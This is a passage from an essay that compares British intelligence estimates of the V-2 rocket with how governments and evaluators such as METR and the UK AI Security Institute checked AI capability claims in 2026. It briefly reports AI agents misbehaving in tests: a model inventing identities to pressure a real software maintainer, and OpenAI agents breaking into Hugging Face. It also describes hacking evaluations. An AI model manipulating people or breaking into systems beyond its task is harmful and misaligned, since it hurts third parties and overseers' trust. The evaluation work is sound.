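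Learning about liquid fuel removed the main reason for thinking the rocket impossible, but it did not correct the estimates of the rocket's weight, and the committee's upper estimate for the warhead then rose to 15 tons. In his lecture, Jones contrasted the rocket experts' estimate of 80 tons for the whole rocket with his own section's correct prediction of 12 tons, but he did not mention that his report of June 1943 had given 40 to 80 tons.

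The Ministry of Home Security had to estimate deaths from these figures. A bomb of two and a half tons had killed 80 people in a London suburb in February 1941. The ministry calculated that a ten-ton warhead might kill 600, although scaling by weight gives only 320. It estimated that one rocket an hour for a month might kill 108,000 people in London, though it expected overlapping craters and evacuation to reduce that number considerably. The actual rockets killed about 2,700 people in Britain in nearly seven months.

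By early autumn 1943 the government had plans to move 100,000 people out of London and 20,000 out of Portsmouth, Gosport and Southampton. In July 1944 the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, pressed to evacuate a million Londoners. Ministers also considered retaliation. Betts writes that in January 1944 the Chiefs of Staff were asked to study gas attacks on the launching sites, with an instruction from Churchill that "moral and political considerations should not be taken into account".

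The estimates became accurate once investigators had pieces of a rocket to examine. In June 1944 a rocket fired from Peenemünde went off course and fell in Sweden, where two British officers found signs that it used liquid oxygen. In Poland, members of the resistance collected fragments around a new German testing ground at Blizna. One of their leaders cycled about 200 miles to a secret airstrip with some of the fragments, and an Allied aircraft flew him out. Jones reviewed the evidence again, assuming that the rocket used liquid oxygen, and reported the correct weights on 10 August.

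Even with correct figures, the British made one last mistake. On 6 September 1944 the Vice-Chiefs of Staff concluded that London need not expect rocket attacks, because Allied armies were overrunning the launching areas in France and Belgium. An intelligence officer at air defence headquarters objected that the rocket could still reach London from western Holland. On 8 September the first rocket to hit London was launched from there and killed three people in Chiswick.

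### Bombing Peenemünde before the argument ended

Ministers approved a heavy raid on Peenemünde on 29 June 1943, at the same meeting where Cherwell called the rocket a hoax. They did not need to settle that question first, because the raid made sense on most views of what was there:

- If the Germans were building a rocket at Peenemünde, the raid would delay it.
- If the rocket was a cover for a flying bomb, as Cherwell suspected, the raid might delay the flying bomb.
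- If Peenemünde was a decoy with nothing behind it, the raid would waste bombs and aircrews.

Jones told the meeting that Peenemünde was one of Germany's two most important experimental stations, so it was very unlikely to be an empty decoy. In the rule p × V > C, p was therefore the chance that the site held something valuable, and it was close to 1.

The air force waited until the nights were longer and it had enough aircraft. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, warned that a weak attack might lead the Germans to move the work somewhere safer. On the night of 17 August, 597 bombers attacked under a full moon, which helped their crews find the buildings but also made the bombers easier for German fighters to find. Forty aircraft, each with a crew of about seven, failed to return.

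Sandys had wanted to kill as many of the scientists and technicians as possible. The raid killed 735 people, including the head of engine design but few other leading engineers. Many of the dead were foreign workers in a forced-labour camp at Trassenheide. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial counts 18 concentration-camp prisoners among the victims.

Portal estimated that the raid caused a six-month delay, as did Group Captain John Searby, who directed the bombers over the target. Dornberger put the delay at four to six weeks in Hunt's account and at no more than two months in Betts's. The lower figures are more believable for research, because the laboratories largely escaped damage. But the raid wrecked the plan to assemble rockets at Peenemünde, and so pushed production underground.

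Even so, the raid may not have changed the date of the first attack by much, because the rocket was still breaking up in the air months later. By mid-March 1944 the Germans had tried to launch 57 rockets at Blizna. Only 26 took off, and four reached the target area. Jones argued that the lost months kept the Germans from firing rockets from France alongside the first flying bombs, which is possible but hard to prove. The move underground also gave the SS more control over the programme, and its prisoners suffered terribly, which nobody in London had foreseen.

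Nine days after the raid, Sandys used similar reasoning to compare two sites in northern France in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (Sandys 1943). At Wissant, the Germans had built concrete platforms with railway turntables within 130 miles of London, but he found no conclusive link to rockets and advised watching the site. At Watten, engineers who studied photographs and a model thought the buildings were for handling large, heavy objects and large quantities of liquid. Sandys argued that nobody would put an ordinary factory so close to British bombers, and recommended an attack as soon as possible. American bombers wrecked the site the next day. The Germans had meant to make liquid oxygen and launch rockets there.

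Other measures did depend on judging the rocket's design correctly. Ten-ton warheads would justify evacuating a million people, but one-ton warheads probably would not. Analysts also spent months searching photographs for giant mortars and projectors, which the Germans never built for this rocket. The Germans launched it from small platforms that they could set up on a road, and interpreters could barely find these platforms even when they knew where to look.

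### What a rival's spending can prove

Secret reports can show that a rival is spending heavily, because a large programme leaves traces such as test stands, new factories and careless talk by officers. By the end of June 1943 this evidence was strong enough to act on, but it could not show that the Germans were right to spend the money. Cherwell thought a long-range rocket so inefficient that a sensible government would not build one. He was largely right about the inefficiency, but the German government built the rocket anyway.

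Other governments' interest in a weapon is weak evidence that it is worth building. In November 1944, with rockets falling on London, Sandys urged the War Cabinet to fund a permanent British rocket programme so that the country would not fall behind others, and he pointed to American and Russian interest. That interest showed only that the rocket had impressed those governments too, and the German rocket's own results were a reason for doubt. Rockets did become decisive weapons once they carried nuclear warheads, so his advice looks better in hindsight than the evidence of 1944 justified.

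Jones's section also had to judge the German uranium project, and correctly found little activity. The low activity did not show that a uranium bomb would fail. Germany had spent heavily on the rocket and comparatively little on the bomb, which the United States was about to make work.

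## How governments check claims about advanced AI in 2026

British officials could not question Dornberger or test his rocket in 1943. Governments assessing what advanced AI can do are better placed, because most developers are private companies that publish claims, sell products and sometimes let outsiders test a model. But the companies also use models they have not released, and they largely decide who may examine them. Independent evaluators, some of them government institutes and others non-profits, do much of the checking by testing AI systems.

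### The official bodies

| Body | Power over AI companies | Resources | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | none, works by agreement | about $80 million a year | tests leading models |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | none, works by agreement | $10 million a year | no permanent leader, no published reports |
| EU AI Office | can demand information and access | more than 125 staff in 2025 | enforcement powers since August |
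| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | none | senior defence officials | report due in January 2027 |
| US Super Intelligence Force | not announced | four senior officials named | newly established |

Britain founded its institute in 2023, inside the government's science department. No law requires companies to give it their models, so it depends on their goodwill. It can still run demanding tests, which carry some risk. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

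The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although most of the leading AI companies are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a bad year there. The department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

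Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that political staff might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. For people outside the government, the lack of published reports matters more than who the officials answer to, because they cannot tell whether an unpublished finding has been softened.

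Some testing work continues around the centre. In July its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened an evaluation platform that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Unseen data matters because a developer can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the score then measures what the model has memorised. In October the company Scale AI published a test of the chemistry risks that models pose, the first from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

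On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models. This came weeks after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government has a good reason to hide test questions, but that reason does not justify hiding what counts as a pass. In October the Federation of American Scientists urged the government to rely on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions (*Towards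 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the AI Office to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through appointed experts, and request access to them, including the source code. The European Commission, which includes the office, can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models on the European market. They largely do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, which is how the most advanced models are first used.

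The US Congress has told the Pentagon to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. The defence act passed in December 2025 ordered the department to form an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI, what rivals are doing, and how commanders could keep control of such systems. The act gives it no right to inspect a company's models, so it will have to rely on what companies and other agencies tell it.

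President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). By November the White House had formally established it and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Company heads signed a voluntary safety accord in September, but the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

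### What Anthropic told its investors

The official bodies publish so little that much of the public evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has to describe its business and risks in a filing with the US securities regulator. Its safety policy also sets a threshold for when AI is speeding up AI research enough to call for extra precautions.

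Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways to reach that threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the company defines as making two years' progress at the old rate in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more staff or buying more computers would not be enough. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues. Anthropic counts both observed and expected doublings.

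Anthropic changed the relevant paragraph of its filing twice. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 9 November, the company had published its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the report's judgement concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

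There is a good argument for counting expectations, because test scores show a speedup in research only months after it happens, and a company that waits for them will take its precautions late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

The company also has mixed motives. False statements in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so the announcement is more credible than a press release. Meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to some expensive plans, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for misconduct by staff and AI systems. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as getting AI to improve AI, with a warning that the firm will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who accept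 that plan may see meeting the threshold as good news. The filing is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's managers expect a large acceleration, but poor evidence of how large it will be.

Outside reviewers had also found problems with the company's earlier statements. In a February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was low, partly based on a staff survey. In May the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and that the survey was too small and coarse to show much about risk. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true but left out how close the figure was to the threshold, and Brinsa (2026)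 argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

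### Tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software.

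The claim was hard to check because describing an unrepaired flaw would help criminals, and the owners had repaired less than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic offered partial evidence in two forms. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The company also published digital fingerprints of some reports it was withholding. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Until the owner repairs the flaw, the fingerprint proves only that some document exists. After the repair, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can confirm that it is the one the company held in April.

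Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests the same month, on tasks it had chosen. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

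With only ten attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The comparison with older models is more reliable because they faced the same simulation. The institute pointed out that its network had no staff or active defences to stop the intruder, much as the brig Dorothea had no crew to shoot at Fulton's boats. The tests showed that the model could attack a weakly defended network by itself, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

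In June, Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. If the trend continued, other models would have reached the same level by about November. It was much less sure that Mythos was more useful in practice than its predecessors for finding flaws. A total in the thousands is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws an older model would have found with the same time and money.

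Anthropic attributed the jump to human research and said that interviews with the people involved had confirmed this. It also admitted that, of all its evidence, this was the hardest to substantiate in public. If AI had produced the gains, they would have counted towards the threshold for accelerated research.

Tests like these are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a failure may only mean that the testers used poor tools or stopped too early. The results also do not carry over to the next model. In June, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. To find out whether this was safe, a government needed new tests of both the model and the safeguards.

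### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An evaluator can learn more from a company's internal records than from a finished model. Bot Mutiny recounts that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined test scores, computer use, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

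METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

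Their main measurement used an index that combines the results of many tests:

- Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including the models of all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than others.

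The lowest of these figures would mean hardly any acceleration, and the highest would be well past the threshold. The index alone could not show whether the threshold had been crossed, so the evaluators also relied on other evidence.

They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, about 0.8 of the extra unit would come from AI and 0.2 from everything else, such as hiring. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They were much less sure of the 80%, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

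Employees' impressions would have given a much higher figure. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa explains that the two numbers can differ so much because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. A government that surveyed AI researchers about their productivity could overestimate the pace of progress several times over.

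Readers have to trust these conclusions because they can't see much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

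Anthropic's reason for not publishing the details is fair, because if they would help rivals go faster, publishing them could worsen the problem the assessment was meant to measure. But that only justifies keeping them from the public. An official bound to secrecy could read the evidence without passing it to competitors, and nobody has reported that any official has read it.

The arrangement had some protections. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it had agreed beforehand that it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This let METR list the subjects of the material it could not show. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes rules for redactions and outside review, so the practice does not rest only on one agreement.

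Other parts of the arrangement were weaker. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computers between safety and capabilities work. One member of the evaluating team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The evaluators also acknowledged that they might lose access to companies if they criticised redactions. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free use of their models. It also works with the British institute and advises the EU AI Office, so several governments rely on the same small organisation and may all repeat its mistakes.

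The assessment is the best published evidence about AI systems in October 2026, but it is weaker evidence about later ones. The evaluators found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but staff described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Models also now answer most of the questions in the index's tests correctly, so further improvement would be harder to detect when it mattered most.

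### Mathematics that checks itself

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a claim in October that required much less trust. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026).

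According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), about 45% of the papers, or some 325, came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The author writes out every step, and a small program accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and the steps before it. The program applies the same test whether a student, a professor or an AI wrote the proof. A sign error like the one OpenAI found would normally make the check fail.

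A reader still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one in the headline. A common mistake is to prove a theorem about a slightly different object, and the checker will accept that proof. But reading a statement and its definitions may take an hour, while reading a long proof can take months. The proofs in the other 400 or so papers have to be read in full. Checking a proof by computer also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, is mathematically well defined, but objected that it had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

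OpenAI showed what its model could do without giving anyone the model. Grindell Matthews had declined to give such a demonstration of his ray. Unusually, there was also a figure for the failures. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), and the model made progress on about 9% of them. That is a very high base rate for problems that mathematicians had left open, but it would be more informative if outsiders knew how OpenAI had chosen the 4,000.

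The results show that AI can now do original research in a field where a computer can check the work. A later model will probably be at least as good at it. The results are weaker evidence about work that a computer cannot check, such as judging which experiment to run or whether a new model is safe. A checker can also grade a model's answers millions of times during training. Laboratories and battlefields cannot provide feedback at that scale, so AI may improve faster in mathematics than in other fields.

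### When the forecasters expect more

One of the main disagreements among forecasters is how far AI's success in mathematics will spread to other fields. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any person, was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

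In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would start improving itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He had explained why he expected long timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He argued that people tend to notice the abilities AI has just gained and overlook the ones it still lacks, many of which come easily to humans, such as handling objects or carrying out a plan over months. He also argued that research needs experiments and computing power as well as ideas, so a million artificial researchers sharing the same computers would not work a million times faster.

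The two forecasts are not quite as far apart as 2030 and 2040 suggest, since matching experts is easier than automating all work. METR's findings partly support both. Research at one company seems to be speeding up, mostly because of AI, but researchers there still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Forecasts that extend a trend can go wrong when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and upward-bending curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, used another measure, the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length had been doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold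 a year, but the newer rate was about tenfold a year, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. From the newer rate, the essay estimated a median of three years to AGI. It also predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on the newer training method behind the recent gains.

Erdil's forecast is easier to score later because it states a probability and a date. Suppose another forecaster gives 60% to the event that Erdil puts at 20%. If it happens before 2029, the odds shift three to one in favour of the other forecaster, and if it does not, they shift two to one in favour of Erdil. Neither result would justify ignoring the forecaster it counts against. A government deciding now can mainly learn from the forecasts that well-informed people disagree by a decade or more, so it needs a plan that does not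 depend on one of them being right.

### China and the proposed Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in its November 2024 annual report. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI companies, cloud providers and data centres, and to give AI projects the highest priority for defence supplies. Its main argument was that China would otherwise acquire AGI first.

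Congress did not fund such a programme in the defence acts that followed. Instead, the act of December 2025 set up the steering committee to study AGI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to use AI for scientific discovery, not to build AGI. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Private companies are spending more on advanced AI than any government programme probably would. That weakens the case for a state project, but it gives the state no more control over the result.

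The public evidence about China's aims is consistent with several intentions. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to a technology whose name translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The difference matters because the commission was worried about the first, while the second includes any modern chatbot. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly concerns adoption. It aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and similar tools in key sectors by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

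Some Chinese companies say that AGI is their goal, and their government supports them. But several publish their strong models for anyone to download, which would be odd in a secret race for a decisive weapon. Beijing may be growing more careful. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but promised that most AI would stay freely exportable and that open releases would get simpler licences (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026).

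On this evidence, China very likely wants to be first in AI, but it is uncertain whether the state has a crash programme to build AGI. It could have one that its published plans leave out. American intelligence agencies may know more, and since October their director has also led the Super Intelligence Force. If they have found such a programme, that would be a reason to expect heavy Chinese spending, but it would not show how close anyone is to a working system.

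## What the weapon cases suggest for AI, and where the comparison fails

Officials who read reports about Chinese AI spending are in roughly the position of the British ministers who weighed secret reports about the German rocket in 1943. Officials who read an AI company's forecast are closer to the Air Ministry in 1924, when Grindell Matthews wanted money for his ray. The argument that the old cases can guide governments on AI has four premises:

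- People who make claims about a new technology usually gain if others believe them.
- The state knows less about the technology than they do.
- Acting on a false claim and ignoring a true one are both expensive.
- A cheap test often settles the dispute.

If all four hold, a government should test claims under conditions it sets, make funding or permission depend on the results, and employ people who can run the tests.

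### How far the premises hold

AI developers have an interest in being believed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that "the takeoff has started", a line quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the investment in AGI to inflated promises, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that such promises tilt policy debates. But a claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain, as when the Wrights wanted $200,000 and their machine flew. If a company would announce that superintelligence was close whether or not it was, an official should barely raise or lower their estimate because of the announcement.

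Developers' warnings are slightly better evidence, because few firms gain by calling their product dangerous. However, a warning about a model's power also advertises the model. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) observes that AI's developers often point out its risks, as genetic engineers did in the 1970s.

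The state knows less than the companies, above all about unreleased models, but the companies don't know everything about their models either. Matthews could have found out in an afternoon whether his ray stopped someone else's engine. The legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that AI systems may have abilities their makers do not at first know about. A law that makes companies report what they know will miss those abilities, so a government needs tests as well as reports.

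For a state that isn't buying the technology, a false acceptance means restricting or subsidising it because of an unfounded claim. Vermeer's example is the American attempt to control exports of strong encryption. The controls cost American software firms sales and left weak options in technical standards, which caused security flaws for decades, while determined foreigners obtained strong encryption anyway. A false rejection would leave a government unprepared for a change as large as the industrial revolution.

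Nobody can put reliable figures on either error. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no foundation, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from. This is a serious objection to using the rule p × V > C for drastic measures. It matters less for measures with a small C, which satisfy the rule under a wide range of guesses.

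Winter and Bullock push the rule much further. They want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparing for transformative AI, and argue that even a 95% chance of waste would leave the spending justified a thousand times over. That depends on how much a successful measure helps. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working, and that a good outcome from transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one:

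- If success raises the chance of the good outcome by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain is 5% × 0.1% × $100 trillion = $5 billion.
- If it raises the chance by 0.01 points, the expected gain is $0.5 billion, half the cost.

The argument easily supports larger budgets for testing bodies that now cost tens of millions of dollars a year, but not unlimited budgets, because it could justify almost any spending if the assumed stakes were high enough.

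Cheap tests settle some disputes about AI but not others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, which was very little evidence of whether it could practise law. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. This objection does not apply to OpenAI's proofs of October 2026, since proving new theorems is what mathematicians do, but it still applies to jobs in which experts disagree about the right answer.

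### Five differences

AI developers sell products that more than a billion people use, while Matthews had a small engine and an invited audience. Their next claim is therefore more likely to be true than his was, and officials can examine much of the existing evidence for the price of a subscription. There are also few claimants. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. A state can examine all five closely, which no inventions board could do with 110,000 letters. But the evidence from these products is about present models, and the boldest claims are about models that do not yet exist.

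No present test can measure what future AI systems will do. The nearest precedent is the uranium bomb, which the British accepted in 1940 on the basis of a calculation. According to Martin and Halina's essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (about 2019), physicists had worked out the principles before the bomb project began, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Engineers can predict some test scores from the computing power they use, but not whether a model will be able to run a laboratory. This weakens confident forecasts and confident dismissals equally. A government can still measure the step before the one it fears, such as how much AI is speeding up research.

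With AI, the state is also often a regulator rather than a buyer. A buyer who doubts an invention can decline it without taking anything from the inventor, but a regulator who doubts a product has to stop a firm from selling it or let the firm go ahead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more it rests on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. This raises the standard of evidence for a ban but hardly changes it for a request for information.

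A government has two other reasons to be stricter when it regulates AI than when it buys weapons. An inventor selling a weapon exaggerates its power, but a developer seeking permission benefits if tests miss a dangerous ability, so a regulator should be slower to trust a test that finds none. And a government that lets a company publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot undo the release once thousands of people have copied them.

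Testing AI can itself be dangerous, whereas Matthews's test on a petrol engine endangered nobody. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites that break-in and two other incidents from 2026 as reasons to worry that companies will not report such incidents.

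The cost of a test, C, must therefore include the harm it might do. A test that costs $1 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage has an expected cost of $11 million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if AI systems take over AI research, nobody will be able to test the later stages repeatedly without risking disaster. It recommends keeping the tolerated risk near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic explosion, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, even that limit meant some 7,000 expected deaths, more than the V-2 attacks caused.

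Finally, a wait-and-buy policy may fail if AI speeds up AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rival states can match the best models within months. If so, waiting is cheap, as it was for Britain with ironclads. Now suppose a country is six months behind the leader. Measured in progress at the old rate, its lag is:

- half a year if research continues at the old rate;
- one year if the leader's research runs twice as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic;
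- five years if it runs ten times as fast, the pace that Hendrycks and colleagues consider.

The gap would then keep growing unless the follower could copy the leader's methods or use equally good AI in its own research. Nobody has observed a tenfold speed-up, so the possibility is a reason to watch the rate closely but doesn't prove that waiting has already failed. A government that plans to regulate also needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing.

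### Which history to use

Vermeer judges historical comparisons by a handful of features: how dangerous the technology is, whether it has both civil and military uses, how much it costs to enter the field, whether it depends on physical things that a government can control, and whether people agree on the risks. None of his four technologies matches AI completely, so he assigns them to different kinds of AI:

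- For AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on controllable hardware, he looks to the international inspection of nuclear technology.
- For AI that poses little danger, he looks to the internet, which private bodies largely ran by consensus.
- For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers the rules that genetic researchers agreed among themselves, and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

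Features such as danger and military value help a government choose rules for a technology that works, but they do not help it decide whether to believe a claim that a technology will work. A death ray would have matched nuclear weapons on both, but none existed. The weapon cases are more useful for judging such claims.

Some writers think AGI is the wrong thing to focus on. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article by Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case by comparing AI to electricity, which barely raised factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their factories around it. Better AI methods likewise have to be turned into products, and organisations have to change before those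 products matter. They conclude that societies will have time to adapt, and that controls designed for a superintelligence would concentrate power in a few firms and governments.

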